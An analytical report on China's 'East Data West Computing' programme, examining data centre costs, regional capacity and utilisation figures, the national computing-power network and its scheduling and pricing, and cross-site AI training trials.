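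Some of the low electricity prices in the west may not last. Caixin reports that Inner Mongolia withdrew its electricity subsidies in 2022 on central government orders, and a company that built a data centre there for the subsidies can't easily move it. Low prices are more likely to last where they come from surplus wind and solar power. According to Carnegie China, Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which have the largest clusters, are among the regions that waste the highest shares of their renewable power because the grid cannot absorb it. Selling this surplus to a data centre costs a wind farm almost nothing, but the data centre also needs power when the wind drops. Tencent's data centre at Huailai, in Hebei province, has its own wind, solar and battery system, which can cover only 15% of the site's yearly demand. The rest comes mostly from the grid, at higher prices.

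### Why electricity can be both 70% and 5% of the cost

The NDRC justified the programme partly by saying that electricity can account for 70% of a data centre's operating costs. Irene and Nick, in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, also published by ChinaTalk, object that it makes up only about 5% of the total three-year cost of a 400-megawatt AI site. They take the 5% from Zakaria's model, which gives these costs for a site in China:

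| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Huawei hardware | $4.2 billion |
| Construction | $2.4 billion |
| Electricity | $350 million |
| Staff | $33 million |
| Water | About $20,000 |

Both percentages can be right, because operating costs exclude the building and the chips. Electricity is 5% of the total cost in the table but 91% of the last three rows, which are the only operating costs in the model. A real site also has repair, network and tax costs, which would bring the 91% down towards the planners' figure.

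The 5% figure depends on some assumptions. Zakaria charges the full cost of the building to the first three years, although it will last much longer, and assumes the site uses 60% of its full power on average. At full load, electricity would cost about $580 million, or 8% of the total, and hardware would still cost about seven times as much.

The 70% figure matters to a telecom operator that rents space and power to customers with their own servers, because the operator doesn't buy the chips. Spread over 20 years, the $2.4 billion construction cost comes to $120 million a year, about the same as the electricity. The 5% figure is a better guide for a company that fills the building with its own AI chips. The planners wrote in 2022, before the boom in AI chips, when far more data centres were like the telecom operator's.

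### Cooling, water and staff

Qingyang's average temperature is between 7°C and 9°C, so outside air can do much of the cooling, but the financial benefit is modest. Lowering the PUE of a 100-megawatt site from 1.25 to 1.2 saves about 44 million kilowatt-hours a year, or RMB 17 million at Qingyang's power price. Cutting the power price by RMB 0.2 per kilowatt-hour would save the site twelve times as much.

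Water costs almost nothing in Zakaria's model, but the estimate is based on a Microsoft site that recirculates its cooling water. Sites that cool by evaporation need much more water. The price is also a poor guide to whether a dry region such as Ningxia has water to spare, and a local government may refuse a permit even if water is cheap.

Skilled staff are harder to find in the west. Irene and Nick cite a 2021 industry report that placed 87.5% of China's data centre talent in the north, east and south of the country. That figure overstates the west's disadvantage a little, since "North China" in Chinese statistics normally includes Inner Mongolia. Hohhot, Inner Mongolia's capital, has trained more than 20,000 computing workers, according to Lian (2026), though many have presumably taken jobs elsewhere. Pay is a minor issue, because doubling it for all 500 staff at a 400-megawatt site would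 add about $11 million a year. Experience matters more than pay. Wang Shen, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Caixin that a lack of local teams can prevent western data centres from using their computing power efficiently.

### Which jobs move easily

Taken together, delay, data volume and power use sort the main kinds of work as follows.

| Job | What matters most | Does it move west easily? |
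|---|---|---|
| Backup and archives | The price of sending a lot of data once | Yes, especially at off-peak times |
| Batch work, such as simulations or overnight document processing | How much computing comes with each terabyte | Usually |
| Training at a single site | Chips and power, after one large transfer | Yes |
| Chat and document inference | Very little data, and a wait that the model itself dominates | Yes, in most cases |
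| Voice assistants | A delay that recurs in every exchange | Often, with some loss of quality |
| Agents that use eastern databases | Many short delays that add up | Yes, if the database moves too |
| Live video analysis | A heavy stream of data that never stops | Rarely |
| Cloud gaming | Delay between the player's action and the picture | No |
| Vehicle and factory control | Delay of a few milliseconds | No |
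| High-frequency trading | Delay of a few microseconds | No |

China Telecom sorted its cloud services in a similar way in 2020, before the programme began. Its cloud business, Tianyi Cloud, assigned backups and offline analysis to Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, and video and online shopping to the four hubs with the most users. Computing for self-driving cars, drones and virtual reality went to smaller sites in every province (Tianyi Cloud, 2022). The scheme has no separate category for chatbots, which were barely a business at the time.

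Storage tolerates delay better than any other job in the table, but it benefits the west least. Archives use little electricity, so cheap power saves their owners little, and they need few AI chips. Storage has still moved west so readily that some analysts call the programme's outcome "Eastern Data, Western Storage", as Hanso notes.

Training has started to move too. A China Mobile manager told Chen that several large-model developers had shifted part of their training to Qingyang, where China Mobile's tenants include Alibaba, MiniMax and Kimi. Each training run can stay within one site, so the developer sends the data once and then needs only a low-bandwidth connection to follow progress. Splitting a single run between provinces is much harder.

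### Does delay keep AI inference in the east?

Many people in the industry think delay limits which computing jobs can move west. Irene and Nick cite a March 2026 report in *Communications Weekly*, a newspaper under the industry ministry, which lists delay as a bottleneck and says that many eastern companies are reluctant to move their work west. Purple Mountain Laboratories recommends training in the west and inference in the east, because inference has to respond quickly and needs relatively little computing. The second reason is weaker for models that reason at length, since they use more computing for inference.

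The first reason is sound for some kinds of inference, such as steering a vehicle, but weak for text. An extra 30 milliseconds is hard to notice when the answer takes half a second to begin, and few companies would pay RMB 0.2 more per kilowatt-hour to avoid it if they had no other reason to stay in the east.

Factors other than network delay also keep computing jobs in the east. Caixin reports that companies often train AI models in the west but keep the centres that run their applications in the east, for closer feedback from customers. That choice has more to do with where engineers and clients meet than with network delay. A company whose customer records are already in Shanghai may also have to move them, or pay for a line between the two sites, before it can use a western data centre. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so even a minor inconvenience can outweigh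 the saving from cheaper western power.

Qingyang offers some evidence that inference can move west. In 2024 China Mobile completed a building there that one of its managers described to Chen as China's first inference cluster with 10,000 Chinese-made chips. Its customers include Meitu, which makes photo-editing apps. China Mobile is also testing the sale of inference to eastern customers by the token, the word fragment that language models process. Its managers have space to fill, and a trial is weak evidence of how much eastern demand Qingyang will win. But China Mobile probably wouldn't have put an inference cluster of that size almost 1,400 km from Shanghai if it expected delay to drive customers away.

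## Where the data centres were built and how much they are used

Since 2022 China has put a large share of its new AI computing in the west, though the east still has more. It is harder to establish how much of this computing is used, because many of the figures come from local governments, which have an interest in reporting large totals, and people in the industry use "utilisation" for several different measurements.

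### Which provinces have the most computing power

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, published data on the distribution of data centres in 2025. In a July 2026 ChinaTalk article, Irene and Nick list the top ten provinces and province-level cities in that data as Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Seven of the ten are in the east. Hebei, which ranks first, surrounds Beijing and contains the Zhangjiakou cluster.

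Irene and Nick treat this ranking as a list of where the chips are, but they don't say what CAICT measured, and local figures don't match its order well. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) puts the province's total at 88 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. Guizhou, one place lower in the ranking, passed 150 EFLOPS that year, according to China Daily (2026). CAICT may have counted before most of Guizhou's growth, or ranked provinces on a composite index instead of raw capacity. Jiangsu's report mentions such an index, on which the province came second.

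Regional shares are more informative. Guo Jin, in a commentary for the business news outlet Yicai (2026), cites government figures that put the east's share of China's AI computing at 55.9% at the end of June 2026, the west's at 32.6%, the central provinces' at 10.6% and the north-east's at 0.9%. According to Irene and Nick, the east had 80% of all computing in 2022. The 2026 figures cover only AI computing, and the official "west" includes Chengdu and Chongqing, but a fall of 24 points in four years is hard to explain by definitions alone.

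### Hub capacities in 2024 and since

Hanso compiled the hubs' capacities and targets from a Chinese trade publication. The newer figures for Guizhou, Qingyang and Zhongwei come from Xinhua in October 2026, and those for Hohhot come from Lian in June.

| Place | 2024, in EFLOPS | Target | Latest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangjiakou | 22.8 (FP32) | 50 by 2025 | |
| Wuhu | No figure | Over 45 by 2027 | |
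| Shaoguan | 50.6 | None listed | |
| Guizhou | 55 | 150 by 2025 | 179 |
| Sichuan | 15 | 40 by 2027 | |
| Chongqing | 3 | 35 by 2026 | |
| Qingyang | 50 | 100 by the end of 2025 | 306 |
| Ningxia | 31 (FP16) | 800 by 2027, in Zhongwei (FP16) | Over 230,000 racks in Zhongwei |
| Inner Mongolia | 50.6 | 79 by the end of 2025, in Horinger | Over 125 in Hohhot |

These figures suggest very rapid growth, but they may be unreliable. The 2024 column adds up to 278 EFLOPS, even though it leaves out Beijing, Shanghai and most of the Yangtze delta. CAICT, citing the National Data Administration, put the total for all eight hubs at only 215.5 EFLOPS in early 2025. The local governments probably used different number formats, and the format is given for only two of the entries. The identical figures for Shaoguan and Inner Mongolia may also be a copying error.

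Qingyang's reported 306 EFLOPS is high for the amount of power its racks can supply. Xinhua reports that the cluster has more than 110,000 standard racks in service, which at 2.5 kilowatts each could power about 275 megawatts of equipment. Reaching 306 EFLOPS in FP16 without sparsity would take about 309,000 Nvidia H200s. In eight-chip servers drawing 10.2 kilowatts each, they would need about 390 megawatts at full power, and Huawei's chips would need more for the same output. So either the total uses a number format that gives a higher figure, or it includes chips that could not all run at once. Some of the sixfold growth since 2024 may come from a change in how Qingyang counts capacity.

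Zhongwei has a more extreme target of 800 EFLOPS in FP16, which would take the equivalent of about 800,000 H100s. Hanso calls this seemingly unfeasible, although the target does appear in Ningxia's government documents. Chongqing has also raised its target, to 100 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2027, but the municipal government's plan counts computing that the city can schedule, even if it is located elsewhere.

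The fastest recent growth may be in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia. The Chinese business blog Saige Dadao (2026) puts the city's operating and planned data centres at 12.5 gigawatts in June 2026, "more than ten times" the 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025. This comparison exaggerates the growth because only the 2026 figure includes planned data centres. The blog attributes the boom to cheap electricity, strong government support and a location close to Beijing.

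### Is the move west an illusion?

Irene and Nick argue that East Data West Computing mostly describes a pattern found in other countries too, in which companies build on cheaper land outside rich cities. Beijing's data centres go to Hebei, Shanghai's to nearby parts of Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui, and Shenzhen's to inland Guangdong. They suggest that "45 minutes outside the city" would be a more accurate slogan. Only four of the eight hubs on the programme's map are remote, which supports their argument. The reasons they give for building near the coast are mostly cost, staff and delay.

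They also think the policy has hurt some of the places it was meant to help. Poorer provinces borrowed to build computing parks on the promise of a new industry, and many may be left with empty buildings and debt. They believe officials have started to back away from the original idea.

Officially, eastern demand is moving west in an orderly way. Hanso's report of this account dates from the programme's third anniversary in February 2025, well before the ChinaTalk article. *China's AI Boom Is Moving Data Centres to the Grasslands* (2026), from the technology site TMTPost, offers a more recent counter-argument. It argues that electricity has replaced capital as the scarcest input for AI, so computing now goes where the power is. It cites the eight hubs' share of more than 80% of national AI computing, but that figure includes the eastern hubs.

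Much of the disagreement is about how to count data centres in places like Zhangjiakou. The government counts one there as a success for the programme, while Irene and Nick, writing in ChinaTalk, count it as a sign that the programme failed to move anything very far. Both definitions are reasonable, but the government promised the west in its slogan, and by that test Irene and Nick are right that most capacity stayed in the east.

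The claim that the western sites mainly serve the inference needs of a sparse local population is harder to defend. Xinhua reports that more than 90% of the users of Guizhou's computing are outside the province. That figure counts users rather than computing hours, and it comes from a government keen to advertise its customers. But Guizhou did not build 179 EFLOPS of computing, twice Jiangsu's reported total, for local inference. The western region has nearly a third of the country's AI computing, so "illusory" is too strong a word for it.

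### DeepSeek and the Wuhu cluster

Hanso cites DeepSeek as proof of the programme's value. DeepSeek's R1 model caused a sensation in January 2025. Hanso says the model is deployed on the Wuhu cluster and that the programme's computing power helps with DeepSeek's training and inference.

The evidence cited is a notice dated 17 February 2025 in which Wuhu's data bureau announced the model's launch in the city. By then R1 had been out for four weeks. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the internal numbers that training produces, so any data centre operator with suitable chips can install a copy without the company's help. The notice records a local deployment of this kind. It doesn't show that DeepSeek trained anything in Wuhu, or that its own service depends on the cluster.

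Many other places also installed DeepSeek models. CAICT lists computing centres in Chongqing, Hangzhou and Lichuan (a small city in Hubei), and a transport company's centre in Yunnan. Wuhu is also in the Yangtze delta hub, so it would be an odd showcase for western computing.

Xinhua writes that computing in Guizhou supported the training of DeepSeek, Kimi and Huawei's Pangu models. It doesn't specify which versions or how much of the training, so Guizhou could have hosted a major training run or a few small experiments.

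### Filled racks, running servers and busy chips

Guo quotes market estimates that western China accounts for only 11% of demand for AI computing, although it has 32.6% of the capacity. If both figures are about right, most of the west's capacity either serves customers elsewhere or is idle, and only data on use can show which.

A data centre's rack fill rate is the share of its racks that hold servers. Server utilisation is the share of installed equipment that is working, averaged over time. Even a working chip rarely reaches its peak speed. CAICT found that AI clusters are doing well if they reach 40% to 50% of their theoretical speed during training. A data centre with every rack full and every server running could therefore truthfully report either 100% or 45%, depending on the measure it used.

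The difference is large at partly empty sites. Irene and Nick cite a *Science and Technology Daily* report on an AI computing centre more than 20 kilometres outside a western city. Fewer than half of its racks held servers, and those servers were less than 30% used, so less than 15% of the building's full server capacity was in use. If the chips reached 45% of their peak speed, the site produced less than 7% of its potential output. It cost more than RMB 30 million a year to run.

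The main published figures measure different things:

| What someone measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Racks filled in Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei | 34–41% | A Beijing industry association, May 2025, cited by Hanso |
| Chip-hours used, out of those available | 36.8% | CAICT for 2025, cited by Saige Dadao |
| Average use of AI computing centres | About 30% | The server maker Inspur's research institute, cited by Saige Dadao |
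| Racks filled at sites with clusters of 10,000 chips or more | Over 70% | Guo, October 2026 |
| Servers used at the same large sites | 25–40% | Guo, October 2026 |

For comparison, a 2021 government plan had aimed for 60% of racks to be in use by 2023.

The 36.8% figure is better evidence about computing for rent than about China as a whole. Commentators often quote it as the share of China's AI computing that is in use, and Guo concludes from it that more than 60% is idle. According to Saige Dadao, customers used 1.4 billion of the roughly 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025. Only 434,000 chips are needed to provide 3.8 billion chip-hours in a year, yet CAICT itself quotes an estimate that more than 2.7 million AI accelerators went to the Chinese market in 2024 alone. The figure must therefore leave out most of the country's chips, probably including those that large technology companies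 keep for their own use.

Guo also contrasts it with a 1% vacancy rate in North American data centres. That rate measures space without a tenant, so it doesn't change if an American company rents a hall and leaves its servers half idle.

The averages cover operators with very different levels of use. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that hardly a single chip in the company's cloud servers was idle. CAICT found the weakest results at centres led by local governments or their state-owned companies, though some of these do well. Ningbo's centre has reported use above 80% since it opened in January 2023, and Lichuan's passed an 80% fill rate within three months of installing DeepSeek. CAICT chose both as good examples, so they are weak evidence of how most local centres perform.

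Electricity use is a check on utilisation that doesn't depend on how operators define it. Data centres in Gui'an used 54% more electricity in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to the Gui'an Power Supply Bureau, quoted in DIGITIMES. That increase is compatible with low rack fill in the same cluster a few weeks later if builders were adding racks faster than customers could fill them.

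### Why centres stood idle in 2024 and 2025

By late 2024 China had nearly 150 AI computing centre projects in operation and almost 400 more planned or under construction. Even counties planned centres, including one in Dong'e, Shandong, costing RMB 1.5 billion. Saige Dadao blames conflicting measures of success. Local officials could meet their targets for investment, racks and computing power by finishing a building, but an operator needs customers who pay by the hour.

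Subsidies widened the gap because some rewarded construction before any customer had signed up. Hanso cites a March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* investigation, which found that struggling property investors were putting money into data centres while local officials gamed the subsidy system. Guo thinks many local governments still run computing centres like property developments, building halls and then waiting for tenants.

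The market was changing while the centres were being built. CAICT estimates that training a large general-purpose model requires a cluster of around 10,000 advanced chips. OpenAI used 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100s for 100 days to train GPT-4. Many local centres have a few hundred PFLOPS (thousandths of an EFLOPS), equivalent to a few hundred H100s in FP16, which is far too little for that kind of training. They could adapt smaller models or run inference. After DeepSeek's free models appeared in early 2025, many companies probably no longer had a reason to train their own.

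These centres were not ready to provide what inference customers need: software that works with their models, engineers who fix faults quickly and, for some services, low latency. Guo estimates that a computing centre usually takes two to three years to build, so by the time sites planned for storage or training opened, customers increasingly wanted model outputs instead of rented hardware.

Too many small centres then competed for the remaining customers. Guo describes a price war among sites with fewer than 500 chips, most of which lose money. An owner who has already bought the chips will accept almost any rent that covers electricity and staff, because the alternative is no income. This pushes rents down for everyone nearby. If rent falls below those running costs, it is cheaper to switch the servers off.

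Popular hardware stayed in demand despite the slump. Guo reports that centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips run near capacity, while most of those with lesser-known brands are idle, because moving a model to an unfamiliar chip takes months of work and may fail. Some high-end chips were still worth 70% of their purchase price after five years.

Western sites that couldn't sell computing often turned to storage. The Beijing association found that some had ordinary processors but eastern customers needed AI chips, and that incompatible software prevented some jobs from running. Storing data or renting out racks avoids both problems. A manager at a local data company said Zhongwei's business was still mainly rack leasing in 2025.

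Official statistics make it hard to tell how many of a data centre's racks are used for AI. AI chips account for 98% of Guizhou's computing power and 96% of Hohhot's, but an AI server can perform hundreds of times as many calculations per second as an ordinary one. A data centre could therefore use most of its racks for storage and websites and still report that nearly all of its computing power is for AI.

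### Whether the 2026 surge filled the idle centres

Daily use of language models in China passed 140 trillion tokens in March 2026, more than 1,000 times the level two years earlier, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives an official count of 602 million generative AI users at the end of 2025, so average use was roughly 230,000 tokens per user per day. Few people read or write that much, so agents and other software that call models automatically probably account for most of it.

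The large companies are short of chips. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told *China Securities Journal* in June 2026 that supply was holding back growth in token use. Tencent had raised its capital spending by only 3% in 2025, less than it planned, because it couldn't buy enough GPUs. A month later, an executive at the chip maker Moore Threads told Yang (2026), also of *China Securities Journal*, that demand exceeded supply, though a chip maker has a commercial interest in saying so.

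State-owned telecom operators have benefited too. Guo reports that China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services grew by 130% in the first half of 2026, and China Telecom's AI computing business by 95%. Both companies have invested heavily in the western hubs, so some of this growth has probably occurred there.

The surge has not filled all the data centres. In June the state-run magazine *Banyuetan* said shortages and idle capacity existed side by side, and blamed a structural mismatch. Articles from September and October still describe widespread idleness, but their main national figures are for 2025 and don't cover any changes after March. Guo's breakdown by type of centre was published more recently, though not all its figures are dated. It puts use at 25% to 45% in most state-owned and western centres with around a thousand chips, compared with 60% to 85% in the best centres of that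 size.

New demand has probably filled the large, well-run sites that use Nvidia or Huawei chips, but raised usage much less at the others. Tencent, for example, cannot relieve its shortage with a few hundred unfamiliar chips in a distant county, even if they are nearly free.

Some racks may now be empty because chips are scarce, whereas in 2024 the obvious explanation would have been a lack of customers. Saige Dadao describes a western park where a new hall, designed for 100,000 Chinese-made chips, had filled less than 20% of its racks by September, possibly because the hardware had not arrived.

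## How the state connects and schedules computing power across provinces

Some Chinese data centres have idle chips while companies elsewhere cannot get enough. The state's response is a national computing network that would let a customer in Shenzhen describe a job and have it run on idle chips in Ningxia. Kendra Schaefer, writing in DigiChina's forum, links the project to US export controls. China can do little to speed up its own production of advanced chips, so it is trying to get more work out of the ones it has.

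The national computing network moves jobs and data rather than computing power itself, as People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) explains. Officials often compare it to a power grid, but electricity is the same whichever plant it comes from, while a computing job may need a particular chip, particular software and a large set of files. By late 2026, officials could use the network to see where most of the country's AI computing was, but it was much less able to send jobs there.

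### Two platforms and their deadlines

Two groups of agencies are building overlapping systems. The industry ministry set out its system in the *Action Plan for Computing Power Interconnection* of May 2025. A national platform will sit above regional and industry ones, and existing platforms, including those of local governments and companies, will adopt its standards. The plan covers only "public" computing power. It doesn't define the term, which presumably means capacity for hire rather than machines that a company or agency keeps for itself. That month, CAICT and the three big telecom operators started a trial network to connect the operators' data centres with other scattered capacity, according to Huanqiu.

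The National Data Administration is responsible for a separate monitoring and scheduling platform. A test version runs at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. The administration's deadlines come from the *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), which the NDRC wrote with the administration and the industry ministry. The guidelines also cover data catalogues, digital identities and data trading, so the deadlines are not specific to computing.

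| Deadline | Industry ministry's interconnection plan | Data infrastructure guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Standards, identifiers and rules; national, regional and industry platforms; leading companies' public computing connected | Pilots of different technical approaches, and a choice between them |
| 2028 | Most public computing in the country connected in a standard way | Basic coverage of large and medium-sized cities |
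| 2029 | None | Main structure in place |

English-language coverage has made the 2028 goal sound firmer than it is. CGTN's *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* describes a "fully connected" national network by then, but the Chinese text calls for "basically" connecting public computing and "gradually" forming an internet of computing power. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the guidelines, notes that they don't identify which ministries must carry them out. This could cause trouble because the two platforms are under different agencies.

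### The 4 trillion yuan

NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi told a press conference on 31 July 2026 that computing networks should receive 4 trillion yuan (about $589 billion) in new direct investment between 2026 and 2030. Jiang added that the investment would come mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). A commentary on the same press conference, Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026), attributes the number to estimates by "relevant institutions". The figure is therefore a forecast of spending by companies, many of them state-owned, and not money the government has set aside, although news reports often call it the network's budget.

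Two other totals are easy to confuse with it. The industry ministry expects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure by 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). This is smaller than the total for computing alone, even though information infrastructure normally includes mobile and broadband networks too, so the two figures must count different things. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) describes a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, with state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom running most of them. Adding the three figures together would probably count much of the same construction more than once.

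Officials give the market a leading role in the network, which is consistent with companies paying for it. On 18 June 2026, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said that market forces would play a decisive role in the network's development, while the commission would coordinate and give policy guidance (Zhang, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*, 2026). The 2025 interconnection plan had already used the phrase "market-led, government-promoted". In May, during a single inspection tour, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called for both a market-oriented approach and stronger state planning, monitoring and scheduling (Xinhua, *Chinese vice-premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network*, 2026). Beijing evidently sees no contradiction between the two, but they could conflict if the cheapest place to run a job is not where planners want it to run.

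### One job, step by step

*China builds platform to hone AI edge* (Ma, 2025) describes a Beijing healthcare company that ran an AI job on computing power in Ningxia for 10,000 yuan. Buying and maintaining servers would typically have cost more than 2 million yuan. This comparison overstates the network's advantage, because renting from almost any cloud company is cheaper than buying servers for a single job.

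A data centre in Ningxia has to register its capacity before anyone in Beijing can find it. Under the interconnection plan, each block of capacity gets a standard code that records its owner, industry, location, type and specifications. Capacity with a code can join the network and the market. A March 2026 notice from Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization says the national node that issues the codes already exists. By September the ministry had approved 17 regional nodes to work under the national one. Industry nodes were at an earlier stage. In March, Shanghai was still inviting applications for them, and wanted builders with at least 50 million yuan of registered capital and operators with a telecom licence.

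The Beijing company then looks for suitable capacity on the ministry's national platform, which is already operating. In August 2025 the platform had more than 100 computing providers and 1,000 registered business users, and it included the platforms of 10 provinces and municipalities. Thirteen months later it had over 200 providers, 10,000 business users and 2,000 products for sale, and was connecting platforms in all 31 provincial-level regions, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). This growth is fast, but the figures count accounts and listings, so they don't show how many users have bought computing power.

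Customers still largely have to choose among the offers themselves. In a 2025 white paper on training across data centres, Purple Mountain Laboratories complains that many so-called scheduling platforms are really online shops. They list specifications and prices, match buyers with sellers and take orders, but cannot dispatch jobs. A real scheduling service would accept the job itself, choose a site by price, speed and network conditions, start and stop the machines, and charge for what the job used. As of August 2025, the institute knew of no successful example of pooling capacity with different owners, chips and locations. It is promoting its own design for such a system, which gives it a reason to criticise existing platforms.

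Scheduling within one company's network is further along. China Mobile's Hubei branch has 27 city-level data centres and 42 computing nodes, some still under construction. Its platform can schedule work across them and also use idle capacity from outside the company. People's Daily reports delays of 1 millisecond within a city, 5 across the province and 10 between Wuhan and the national hubs.

Computing power has no common pricing unit. The interconnection plan calls for rules on measuring, pricing and trading it, and for trials of services sold by the "card-hour", an hour's use of one AI chip. An hour on a fast chip is worth far more than an hour on a slow one, so card-hours from two sites are hard to compare. One company, DataCanvas (九章云极), has created its own unit, which its chairman, Fang Lei, told *China Securities Journal* equals 312 trillion calculations per second for one hour and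 costs 18 yuan. An Nvidia A100 can do that much computing in an hour at its peak FP16 speed.

DataCanvas charges customers for the calculations they run rather than the time they rent a chip. Fang says that most customers, apart from developers of large models, rarely use more than 20% of a GPU's capacity in a single application. At 20% use, hourly rental makes each calculation cost five times as much as it would on a fully used chip. Charging by calculation shifts the cost of idle capacity to the provider, which then has a reason to use it for other jobs. A national network would need a similar billing system, but every provider would have to measure use in the same way.

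By September 2026, China had more than 70 channels carrying data between computing hubs and other key regions. The guidelines call for links of 400 and 800 gigabits per second between hubs and places with high demand, and for prices based on more than a line's capacity. The NDRC also wants to add direct lines between hubs, according to GMT8 Press' *Strengthen the integration of the algorithm network and innovation* (2026).

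The fastest transfers have taken place on a research network, the China Environment for Network Innovation (also called the Future Network Test Facility), which has 55,000 km of fibre in 40 cities. It sent 72 terabytes of telescope data from Guizhou to a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours, compared with 699 days on the traditional internet, according to China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025). The test ran at about 100 gigabits per second, which is very fast for one customer. The 699-day figure implies a connection of less than 10 megabits per second, slower than ordinary home broadband. On a rented 1-gigabit line, the transfer would take about a week.

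Once the data arrives, the job runs at the Ningxia site like any other. Large sites already take work from distant cities. In Zhengzhou, tens of thousands of Chinese-made accelerators at the core node of the national supercomputing internet process jobs from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president at the Henan branch of the server maker Sugon, says that moving jobs between centres and smoothing peaks has raised use across that network from under 50% of capacity to full load. If true, this is the best evidence that scheduling can fill idle machines, but Sugon has an interest in the claim because it sells such machines, and fast-growing AI demand may explain some of the increase.

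Payment is the least developed step. Customers can pay a provider or platform under an ordinary contract, but there is not yet a national system for metering and settling jobs. In October 2026, Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* still listed token-based metering and billing among services that should help new platform companies grow. The division of revenue is also unsettled. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling product, told People's Daily in June that the industry still had to work out how to share the benefits and whether it needed a single scheduling authority.

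### Why a free chip may be no use

Developers rarely write instructions for an AI chip directly. They call libraries of common operations, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, which the chip's maker has tuned for its own hardware. Other libraries handle communication between chips. A job built on Nvidia's libraries will not run on Huawei's Ascend chips until someone replaces those calls. They must then check that the results still match and find out why some parts have become slow.

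This problem is worse in China than it would be if one supplier dominated the market. Purple Mountain Laboratories describes the country's advanced AI chips as few, mixed and scattered. Export controls make Nvidia's best chips scarce, several Chinese designs compete to replace them, and local building projects have spread the hardware across many cities. A platform may therefore find 500 free chips, only 60 of which the customer can use.

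The institute's remedy is a store of ready-made software packages, one for each type of chip. After choosing a site, the scheduler picks the matching package and fills in the memory, storage and network settings. This would spare the customer much of the configuration, but someone has to prepare and maintain a working version for each type of chip. The interconnection plan covers part of that work by supporting operation libraries and development tools for new types of chip.

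Besides the number of free chips, the scheduler also needs to know how much memory each has and how they are spread across servers, which a national total in EFLOPS does not include. Two chips with the same arithmetic speed can differ in memory, so a model that fits on one may not fit on the other. Chips in the same server exchange data much faster than chips in different servers, so ten empty servers with eight chips each can run jobs that 80 free chips scattered over 40 half-used servers cannot.

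Owners of computing power also have reasons to hesitate. Each has its own network, management software and customer accounts, and connecting them to an outside scheduler takes work and means giving up some control. Owners whose chips are busy gain little from it, while those with idle chips may not want competitors to see how many they have. Purple Mountain Laboratories expects providers to cooperate on a job if it runs smoothly and they can divide the fees clearly, which again depends on common metering. Customers hesitate too. The institute writes that many companies avoid even the public cloud because they can't let their data out, can't move it easily or don't trust the provider.

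### Training one model at several sites

Two sites that train a single model together have to exchange results throughout the run, and the amount depends on how the developer splits the work. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare the main methods in *GeoPipe*. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of each layer of the model and combine their results after every layer, so they have to be close together. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few layers and passes its output to the next group. In data parallelism, each group has a full copy of the model and works on different data, and the groups combine their corrections at the end of each step. Pipeline and data parallelism can both work between cities.

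Data parallelism needs a very high-capacity link between sites. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the corrections sent each round come to 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Liu Yunjie, who leads the Future Network Test Facility, says that training a model of this size across sites takes more than 500,000 rounds. Each site would send 100 petabytes over the run, a thousand times the size of a 100-terabyte training dataset. Pipeline parallelism sends less data. Purple Mountain Laboratories puts each transfer at a few gigabytes and considers a link of tens of gigabits per second fast enough.

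When one stage of a pipeline sends its output late, the next group of chips sits idle and the delay spreads to later stages. Dai and colleagues tested a way to reduce this waiting with 64 Ascend 910B chips in three data centres, joined by 120 km of fibre with a total capacity of 3.2 terabits per second. Their software starts extra batches early, so the chips have work to do while they wait for data. Compared with a standard schedule, it cut the share of time lost to waiting by up to 79%, but shortened each training step by only about 9%. These figures imply that waiting took up about 11% of each step before the change and 2% after it. The method also uses more of each chip's memory, which limits how many extra batches it can start.

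Distance also disrupts remote direct memory access (RDMA), the usual way of moving data between AI servers, in which one machine writes directly into another's memory. The sender relies on acknowledgements from the receiver before it continues. *MatchRDMA* (2026) explains that a longer path leaves more data in flight, which makes losses and wasteful resending more likely. On an 800-gigabit link, the data in transit or awaiting acknowledgement at any moment grows from about 0.2 megabytes over 200 metres of fibre inside a building to 120 megabytes over 120 km and 1.5 gigabytes over 1,500 km.

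The best-documented large trial used 1,024 GPUs in two data centres 120 km apart. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the distance reduced performance by 3%. The researchers, from China Telecom and Huawei, kept as much traffic as possible inside each building, adjusted how much each server could send and gave priority to the most urgent data. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*, which appears to be an earlier report on the same cluster, gives the link speed as 800 gigabits per second per wavelength of light. The model had 175 billion parameters and trained at over 95% of its single-site speed.

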